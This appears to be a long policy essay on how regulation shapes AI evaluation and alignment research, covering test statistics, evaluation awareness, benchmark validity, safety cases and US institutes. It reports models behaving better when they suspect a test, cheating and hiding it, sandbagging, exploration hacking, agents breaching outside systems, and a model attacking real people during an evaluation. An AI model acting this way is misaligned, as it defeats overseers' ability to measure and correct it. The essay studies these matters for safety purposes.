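That may not be reassuring, because a company whose agents complete a million tasks a day could have nearly 10,000 bad acts a day without contradicting the test. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 clean runs and a reliable way to recognise a bad act in each. An automatic scorer can check whether a model found a hidden flag, but someone may have to decide what the user would have wanted to know before judging whether the model misled them.

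The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Three hundred office tasks with polite users reveal little about how a model behaves when it is about to miss a deadline, has found a stray password, or is working with a hundred copies of itself. An official can write the conditions of a hacking test into a rule, but nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use a general-purpose model.

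Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that publicity adds to the imbalance. A finding that a model can do something frightening makes almost as good a headline if it happened in 1 per cent of runs as in 50. A careful estimate of how often a model misbehaves gets much less attention. Developers also gain from dramatic capability results, because evidence that a model can scheme or hack suggests it is powerful. They can encourage such results by choosing which evaluators to use and what to include in a system card.

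Leicht wrote when OpenAI's o1 model was still a current example. Misbehaviour outside the laboratory has since made news too, as when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. A developer also has an interest in a dramatic result only until a high score would oblige it to delay a product or build expensive safeguards, which gives it a reason to prefer a lower one. Leicht's argument is therefore strongest for capabilities that impress customers and investors without triggering any such obligation.

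Leicht also explains why officials would struggle to agree on a threshold for scheming. When a model deceives its operators in a test, people who already worry about AI see a dangerous model, while sceptics think the prompt led it to do so. He thinks focusing more on propensity would help, because sceptics could less easily object that the testers asked for the bad behaviour. But regulators find evidence about propensity harder to use.

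OpenAI says in a footnote that its guidance doesn't try to resolve how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or propensity, and that more work is needed on how the harness affects such tests. A regulator that adopted the guidance as its standard would have detailed instructions for measuring hacking skill but almost none for measuring honesty.

Government bodies still commission propensity research. In June 2026 UK AISI released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It covers five languages, in text and speech, and draws on the ways real users ask. This behaviour may have suited a public body because it is unusually easy to define and score, whereas nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model would take power if it could.

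### Models that recognise a test

A clean result on a propensity test is less informative if the model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

As a rough illustration, if that figure applied to the 300 clean runs, the model would have considered the possibility of a test in 288 of them, leaving 12. Testers who trusted only those 12 could conclude only that the rate of bad acts was below about 22 per cent. This calculation is pessimistic because a model can suspect a test and still behave normally. But it may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so even those 12 runs aren't certain to be reliable.

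Researchers know less about how often suspicion changes behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum author cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, a judge connected those signs to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, which an official would need to know to correct a score.

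Another forum author, peralice (2026), tried to measure the effect directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Models were given a task that tempts them to cheat. In half the runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent.

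The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison covers one environment, and peralice chose the wording because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. Even so, a drop that large means a low cheating rate in an obvious test isn't enough to show that a model rarely cheats elsewhere. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs across peralice's wider benchmark, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

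Regulators could ask evaluators to report how easily models can tell that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a method. The researchers showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the one from a test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

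These scores show how well models can recognise a test when asked directly, but not how often they consider the possibility unprompted or what they do next. The scores also depend on the method, and using one fixed set of questions for every model understated some models' ability to recognise tests. Still, evaluators can publish Li and colleagues' number beside a safety score, and an official doesn't need to understand the method in detail to be wary of a good result on an easily recognised test.

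In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task through software they might rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

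Models can also distort capability tests by *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52 per cent of those runs, and in none of the comparison runs, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it was aware of being in an alignment evaluation. The answers are reassuring about GPT-5.5's scores, but they don't show what it would do if it didn't suspect a test for sandbagging.

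Evaluation awareness gives officials another reason to rely on capability tests. A model that detects a test can fake good behavior or deliberately underperform, but it can't fake solving a hard problem without cheating the scorer, and people can check for cheating.

### Whether a score measures the right thing

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property its designers say it measures. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains that the "construct" is a trait nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability. Unlike length, "deceptiveness" has no agreed definition, so it is harder to tell whether a test measures it.

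*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports on a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition, and nearly half were published without any argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

Some of the abilities regulators care about most have hardly any benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. These abilities are central to loss of control, one of the four risks in the EU's Code. Counting questions may understate how much testing exists, since evaluators often study such abilities by letting an agent act in a simulated environment. But the shortage of benchmarks helps explain why the Commission pays contractors to write new tests for this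 risk rather than only collecting existing ones.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to look for validity problems. Two benchmarks that measure bias should rank the models in a similar order, and they should agree less with a benchmark that measures reasoning. The capability benchmarks generally agreed with one another even when they were supposed to measure different abilities, while safety benchmarks with the same label often did not agree.

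Companies often report accuracy on the benchmark BBQ as their only measure of bias in a new commercial model. In one BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ matched their ranking on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their ranking on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore improve its score by building a model that reasons better but is no fairer.

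Format also mattered. Using the same kind of scoring predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than claiming to measure the same thing did. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the safety tests are bad, because a word like "bias" can cover several separate problems. Still, a regulator couldn't replace one bias test with another and expect the same companies to pass.

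Some tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others measure whether it answers harmless requests that look suspicious. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second. If a rule limited only how often models answer harmful requests, a company could comply with a model that refused to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a painkiller.

### Public benchmarks and private tests

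A fixed public benchmark meets most of an official's needs. Anyone can run it, compare the results and find mistakes in the questions, and it costs little to repeat. But it loses value as its questions, or very similar ones, appear in training data, which raises scores more than the underlying skill. Eventually the benchmark becomes *saturated*, meaning every leading model scores near the top and the result no longer distinguishes between them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that if such problems are widespread, rules based on benchmark results have an unreliable foundation.

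A saturated score can also hide differences that matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, over repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

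The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because its designers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. But the gap between the two kinds of score matters to a regulator. A hospital needs a model that is right every time, so the consistent score is the relevant one. A criminal may need only one success and can try again after each failure. If a filter blocks 97 per cent of independent attempts to get a recipe for a nerve agent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once, even though the 97 per cent figure would look excellent in a compliance report.

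The European Commission avoids some of these problems by keeping its contractors' new tests private. OpenAI likewise recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. But tests are hard to keep private, because an outside evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers. The AI Security Institute therefore recommended guarantees that developers won't log what testers send.

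Secret tests can also conflict with fair proceedings. A company facing a fine would want to see the questions its model had failed, in case some were ambiguous or the answer key was wrong. The new EU regulation provides for access to the file but also protects confidential information, and the Commission will have to reconcile the two the first time a company disputes a private test. If it shows the company the questions, it may have to replace them.

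*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish how models did on each question, so that other researchers could find faulty questions and check what the test measures. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing about 20 per cent of their questions and keeping the rest private. A regulator could similarly publish old questions as it retired them, which would work well for questions about arithmetic or coffee mugs but less well for questions about virology.

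### Better software, statistics and reports

Because governments need legible tests, they have also paid for tools that researchers use for other purposes. UK AISI wrote Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, for itself and other evaluators. METR has since moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect from its earlier system, as OpenAI notes, and it re-evaluated models after the change to keep its estimates comparable. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at UK AISI, developed a method for measuring evaluation awareness that works with any test written for Inspect. In June 2026 UK AISI released an engineering playbook and more of the software behind its evaluations. A university group that wants to study deception can use all of this instead of building its own.

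Official demand has also supported better statistics. The Canadian work on estimating rare failures, funded through the Alignment Project, addresses the weakness in the example of 300 clean runs, which is that testers can't do enough runs to observe a one-in-a-million failure directly. Alignment researchers also need such methods to find out whether a new training technique has made bad behaviour rarer.

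Reporting is improving more slowly. OpenAI wants evaluators to state what claim they are testing, which system they tested, how much computing they allowed and how they tried to bring out its abilities. It also wants them to explain how they checked for cheating on the task, refusals, leaked answers, broken questions and sandbagging. OpenAI hopes this will inform national and international standards.

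It is odd for a developer to advise its own evaluators, and OpenAI has some interest in the details, since it asks them to run its models through at least one of its own products, the coding agent Codex. But most of the advice would lead evaluators to find more dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's models, so it is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

This advice addresses a large gap in how evaluations are reported. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on evaluations of advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside organisations. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine points. Three are general principles: justifying choices, stating assumptions and admitting limitations. The other six cover who did the evaluation, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the process was protected from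 conflicts of interest, and who reviewed it.

The average score was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but poorly on access and resources (0.35). They scored only 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. These scores measure how fully a report described the work, so a bad evaluation could score well if it was fully reported. The scores also predate the Code's reporting duties.

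Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", a short standard form covering all nine points, which a developer could also add to a system card. They found that most of the 21 governance frameworks they reviewed offered little guidance on rigorous reporting. Government testers' own reports were not always better. An early UK AISI report scored 0.67, and two reports from government institutes in late 2024 scored 1.25 each, well above average, but all three scored zero for integrity.

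## Safety cases as a route from regulation to alignment research

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can connect an evaluation score to the decision to release a model, which even a fully reported evaluation doesn't do. In other industries, safety cases often inform "go/no go" decisions such as whether to build, buy or license a system, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They matter to alignment researchers because the argument may need evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce.

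### How the argument fits together

Suppose a company wants its engineers to use an AI agent that changes the company's code. The *top claim* in its safety case might be that the agent, given certain permissions, will not plant a serious security flaw in the company's products over the next three months. The claim has to name the system, the setting and the harm, because nobody can check a claim that the agent is simply "safe".

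The company then divides the top claim into *sub-claims* that it can support separately. One might be that human reviewers would catch any flaw the agent planted, and another that outsiders can't hijack the agent by hiding instructions in web pages it reads. The *argument* is the reasoning from the sub-claims to the top claim, including the reasons to think no other route leads to the same harm. Each sub-claim needs *evidence*. To test the reviewers, the company could tell the agent to plant 400 flaws among ordinary changes and count how many the reviewers catch.

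Suppose the reviewers catch 396 of the 400 flaws. Someone should then look for doubts that could defeat the argument, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. The reviewers may have been unusually alert because they knew about the trial, or the agent may have deliberately made its flaws easy to spot. A miss rate of 1 per cent is also reassuring only if the agent rarely attempts sabotage. An agent that made 10,000 changes a month and sabotaged every one would get about 100 flaws a month past the reviewers. The company can answer a doubt with more evidence, narrow its top claim, or admit the doubt and let managers decide whether to accept it.

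Safety cases come from older industries whose regulators once relied on detailed rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules didn't encourage developers to assess their systems' safety thoroughly. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people. Defence, aerospace and self-driving car companies use them too. The approach suits AI because officials can't list in advance every test that a new model will need.

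### Who asks for safety cases

The EU's Code of Practice comes close to requiring a safety case. In its report to the AI Office, a signatory has to justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. California's law requires less. OpenAI (2026) responded to both in May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's safety practices match those rules. The framework covers the models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, if the risk is that they will get around human oversight.

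Company policies had already moved in this direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars releasing a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future models that cross capability thresholds.

OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

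The guidelines divide the safety case into alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to Bu Shuqing (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for a Chinese financial news site. For alignment training, staff have to review the data, improve the automatic graders and fix exercises in which a model could score well by cheating. They also have to track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, setting out any flaws in the safety case and an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. The senior reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

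OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, and had divided a model's life into the stages of research, use by staff and public release. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

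During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal Slack messages and the company's source code, and alignment becomes a larger part of the safety case. OpenAI therefore tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding sessions to see how it behaves.

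OpenAI tightened these requirements after its agents breached Hugging Face in July, so its safety cases are better evidence that accidents create demand for safety arguments than that laws create it.

### From "it can't" to "it won't"

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments for safety into four kinds. An *inability* argument is that the model can't cause a catastrophe. A *control* argument is that measures around the model would prevent one. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the model could cause a catastrophe but won't. A *deference* argument relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers, and would become relevant only if AI systems were much more powerful than those of 2024.

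A developer can make an inability argument with capability tests alone. If a model with good tools and plenty of time can't complete any serious part of a cyberattack, its goals hardly matter. But the argument fails once a later model passes the tests. For cyber offence, the argument was in doubt by August 2026, when OpenAI warned that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level.

Developers can guard against misuse with filters, identity checks and restricted access, which require little alignment research. These measures do little if the danger comes from the model itself, so the developer has to contain and monitor the model or show that it is trustworthy. Capability tests can't show that, and behavioural tests are weak evidence if the model detects that it is being tested. The developer needs to know what training rewarded, what goals the model acquired and whether its internal activity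 matches its answers. A regulator could therefore create demand for alignment and interpretability research just by requiring a convincing argument that the model is safe.

Anthropic's risk reports already show this shift. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) examined the risk that the model would sabotage work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. The first of its three key claims was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks. Anthropic was also "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. In the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, limited reliability had become a supporting reason to think that the model couldn't undermine Anthropic's assessment of its alignment. Two months later, the *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) examined narrower abilities, such as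 keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that people can't read.

By August, the inability claim was that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) adds seven other claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support this, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Several of these come from alignment research that a developer with a much weaker model wouldn't have needed.

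Each sub-claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". How well they support "very unlikely" together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of the four lines of evidence has a one-in-five chance of missing a hidden problem. All four would miss it about once in 625 cases if their errors were independent, but perhaps as often as one case in five if they shared a flaw. Evaluation awareness could be such a flaw, since it could distort both the current assessment and assessments of earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

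### A safety case based on debate

No company has published a strong trustworthiness argument for a model that clearly exceeds human ability. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes what one might look like. Its details are hypothetical, and some of the evidence it relies on doesn't exist yet.

Their imaginary system is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages that research, for example by producing false results. The company runs two copies. One discusses research ideas with staff but can't run code. The other works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, does one to two weeks of human work and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

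Staff can't reliably judge such papers, so ordinary training might reward work that only looks good. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who is right. Suppose the agent reports that a new filter removes 95 per cent of dangerous documents from training data. Its opponent disputes this, and the debate narrows to one sub-claim, perhaps that no document appears in both the training set and the test set. The judge may be able to check that in a few minutes, while checking the whole paper would take weeks. If a false conclusion always depends on a false step that the opponent can find, honesty should be the winning strategy.

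Buhl and colleagues' safety case rests on four claims.

#### Claim 1: training has reached an approximate equilibrium

At equilibrium, neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. The developer needs evidence that the debaters have learned to play this well. Reward that rises and then levels off isn't enough, because a model might avoid trying certain strong counterarguments so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*, and it would make a debater look fully trained when it wasn't.

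The developer therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent against it. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. Another is to take many answers from a weaker, trusted model, pick the best, and use it as a minimum for what the stronger model should find.

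Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain a robust guarantee and strongly expect that it will require new methods for examining models' internals. But they see an advantage in their framing of the problem, because researchers would only have to detect whether a model is giving up reward on a clear objective, without having to define "scheming".

#### Claim 2: a system at equilibrium is mostly honest

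The sketch requires a system at equilibrium to make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′. The evidence would be a mathematical analysis of the debate's rules, along with data on how reliably human judges reward correct answers.

This has a theoretical basis. If the debaters had unlimited computing power, debate with cross-examination could let a judge with far less time settle any question in NEXP, a very large class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Real debaters have limits, so a dishonest one can use an *obfuscated argument*, a long chain of reasoning with an error that neither side has the computing power to find. In earlier versions of debate, this could force a draw.

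In the newer *prover-estimator* version, one debater breaks its conclusion into sub-claims and the other assigns each a probability. The second debater can therefore express doubt without locating the error, and the reward should make obfuscation a losing strategy. The method works only if small changes in these probabilities don't greatly affect the conclusion. When they do, the system gives no answer. This is safe, but the method would be useless if it happened often.

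Experimental support for debate is limited. Debate improves judges' accuracy when the debaters have information the judges lack, such as a text only the debaters can read. So far, this benefit hasn't appeared when the gap in information is smaller or absent. This matters because a superhuman system's main advantage might be better reasoning about the same facts the judge has.

#### Claim 3: the system stays honest in use

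New research questions will differ from those in training, and the system might become less honest as a result. The developer would keep training it through debate after deployment, and would need to show that the error rate never rises above a second limit, ε. This depends on how quickly training corrects new errors and on whether the exploration guarantee continues to hold, which it might not as the questions change.

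#### Claim 4: a small error rate can't cause unacceptable harm

The last claim concerns the setting. Let ρ be the most value that any single decision can lose compared with the best one, and *k* the number of decisions the system makes before retraining. The setting is *low-stakes* if ρ*k* is small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, the system's total loss over *T* decisions would grow at most in proportion to ρ*k*√*T*. If the number of decisions quadrupled, this limit on the total loss would only double, so the limit on the average loss per decision would halve.

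Suppose the agent answers 14 questions between rounds of retraining and the worst possible answer wastes €50,000 of research. Then ρ*k* is €700,000, which a large AI company could easily afford to lose. But suppose the company relies on one false result and trains its next model with a method that hides misalignment. The harm from that answer has no obvious limit, so a low average error rate is not reassuring.

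Buhl and colleagues give several reasons to think the setting is low-stakes, including the offline data centre, the regular resets and the assumption that the system isn't extremely superhuman. These make it plausible that the agent couldn't escape or coordinate a long plan, but they are less convincing as reasons to rule out harm from subtly wrong research that staff believe and act on. Buhl and colleagues also discuss ways to extend the argument to high-stakes settings, but that problem remains open too.

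Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently make a strong alignment argument on this basis. The sketch is still useful because it replaces the vague question of how to align a superhuman system with narrower problems that mathematicians or interpretability researchers could work on separately.

### Interpretability as release evidence

Interpretability has already informed decisions about real models. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often. An outside tester who saw only the model's ordinary answers would have slightly overestimated how well it behaved.

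A language model's working state consists of *activations*, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. A newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates them into text using two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of activations into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activations.

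The researchers scored reconstruction from 0, which is no better than always guessing the average activation, to 1, which is perfect. The copies scored 0.3 to 0.4 after preliminary training on summaries of text, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. A high score doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The preliminary training and a penalty for drifting too far from it keep the text readable, but researchers have to check separately whether it is true.

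During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The translated activations suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. In one transcript that mentioned vodka, the model still replied in Russian after researchers changed the drink to champagne. The readings led investigators to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

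The audit also found cases where Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the method detected such recognition on 26 per cent of problems in a standard programming benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. In a separate case, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the method revealed internal reasoning about how to avoid detection. Either finding could defeat a safety case that relied only on the model's answers and written reasoning.

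The discovery of the faulty data is the strongest of these results because anyone with access could inspect the data and confirm the problem. Nobody can directly check what a model "believes" about a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed as expected. They found fewer signs of test recognition after making the test prompts more realistic. They also tested whether editing a reading would alter the model's behaviour. When they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the next line changed to match about half the time.

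The readings can be wrong in their details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the method might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Dubach adds that the readings depend on which layer of the model researchers examine. He also warns developers not to reward models for producing harmless-looking readings, since this could teach a model to satisfy the reader. For now, the method is much better at suggesting where to look for problems than at ruling them out.

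The method may still help outside evaluators. In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, AI auditing agents with the method found the root cause more often than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data, which developers rarely share. But an evaluator would need access to the model's activations.

### Has the demand reached researchers?

The clearest example of a gap in a safety case leading to new research comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute based the alignment section of its research agenda on the debate sketch. A month after the sketch appeared, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the prover-estimator method that the sketch needed. The institute's Alignment Project also funds outside work on many related problems.

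But Irving and two colleagues had proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, six years before the EU AI Act became law. The safety case gave this existing research programme a list of precise problems and an institutional home. The institute also can't require a developer to produce a safety case, so the demand for safety cases comes from a government body's curiosity and concern rather than a legal duty.

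Companies have hired people for this work. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026, had all worked on safety cases. Wang worked on OpenAI's own programme, Korbak led the institute's sketch of a control argument, and Balesni led an early paper that dealt partly with trustworthiness. Their careers suggest that AI companies will pay for these skills but may not keep the few people who have them.

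OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Goodfire, an interpretability company that once sold mainly a research technique, now has a role in assurance. The September guidelines also require researchers inside OpenAI to look for the cause of a serious misalignment incident, for example by removing part of the training process to see whether the behaviour disappears. The results could help explain more generally how models acquire bad habits.

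This is encouraging but weak evidence that regulation produces alignment research. No developer appears to have announced a grant or research post to fill a gap in a document required by a regulator. The companies doing the most relevant work had other strong reasons to do it, including accidents, public pressure and the need to understand their products.

### Persuasive documents and easy arguments

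A safety case can persuade people that a system is safe without showing that it is. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

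Anthropic's appeal to experience with earlier models is open to the same criticism, though it is only one of four supporting sub-claims. The company also has a stake in the conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, while OpenAI paused some of its training.

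Writing the argument down at least gives critics something to attack. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi says he used to doubt these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information it didn't have to disclose. He adds the condition that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst. OpenAI's dissent reports are a sensible precaution against such omissions, although a dissenter paid by OpenAI isn't fully independent.

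The timing of a safety case affects how honest it can be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that developers often write alignment safety cases to justify a system they have already built, whereas engineers in established industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A team that starts writing a week before release will look for reasons to proceed. OpenAI's plan to require documentation before training continues would improve on this if the company keeps to it when a competitor is ahead.

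Reviewers also tend to know less than the people who write the reports. The AI Office's safety unit is small, and a single report may draw on machine learning, computer security and the statistics of rare events. Reviewers are like the judge in a debate, who has to assess an argument that may contain an error the judge can't find. An expert opponent would help, as in debate, because officials can often judge a specific objection that they couldn't have found themselves. METR did something similar for Anthropic's pilot report, agreeing with its overall conclusion but criticising parts of the reasoning. The AI Office could ask members of its scientific panel to do the same, provided they had enough access and time.

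The most serious objection to safety cases as a source of alignment research is that developers can choose the easiest argument. OpenAI's reliance on containment and monitoring during research is reasonable, since the company can't yet show that its models are trustworthy. But this approach creates more immediate work for security engineers than for researchers who study how models acquire goals. A company could strengthen its containment for years without ever funding those researchers.

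Containment becomes less attractive as companies give models more freedom. An agent that has to send email, spend money and change live software can't do its job in a sealed data centre, and people can't review millions of actions a day. Commercial pressure may therefore push companies towards trustworthiness arguments even if regulators don't. The AI Office could speed this up by requiring a separate trustworthiness argument for any model that works with little supervision on systems outside its developer's control. A company that faced such a rule today would have to withhold the model or exaggerate its evidence, because the research needed for an honest argument is unfinished.

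## What happens to research when political demand disappears or returns

Laws and official institutes create demand for safety research, but a new government can quickly end that demand. Suppose a non-profit tests AI models for one agency. The agency pays for the work, persuades developers to share unreleased models and uses the results to advise ministers. After an election, the new ministers don't want the advice. The non-profit's income stops when the contract ends. Its access to unreleased models may stop sooner, because developers gave it access to please the agency. The non-profit still has its tests, but if the agency insisted on secrecy, no other customer has seen them.

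A donor could replace the money but not the access. Expertise disappears more slowly. If 30 per cent of the researchers leave each year and the non-profit can't replace them, 7 of the 20 will remain after three years. A government that becomes interested again at that point will have only those 7 researchers and a set of tests for obsolete models to work with.

The US government has come close to dropping and then restoring its demand for AI safety work. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Less than a year and a half later, his administration was asking companies to let it test their models before release.

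### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Biden signed the earlier order on 30 October 2023. It required developers, under a law on defence production, to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government and share the results of their safety tests. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing. Two days later the government announced the US AI Safety Institute within NIST.

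Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for 2024. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety that April. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release, and by the end of the year it had tested one from each company together with its British counterpart. But Congress had never passed a law establishing the institute, and the companies could withdraw from the agreements at any time.

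Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. From January 2026, the bill would have required yearly outside audits of developers whose largest models cost more than $100 million to train. The veto ended this demand for auditors before any had started work, so nobody lost a job. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report influenced SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 kept the first bill's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the compulsory audits.

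Trump's repeal in January 2025 ended the federal reporting duty. A regulation proposed by the Commerce Department to make the reports quarterly never took effect. The institute survived because Congress funded it and its access to models came from voluntary agreements. But its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and news reports warned that NIST might dismiss about 500 recently hired employees. The institute had no place at that month's international AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

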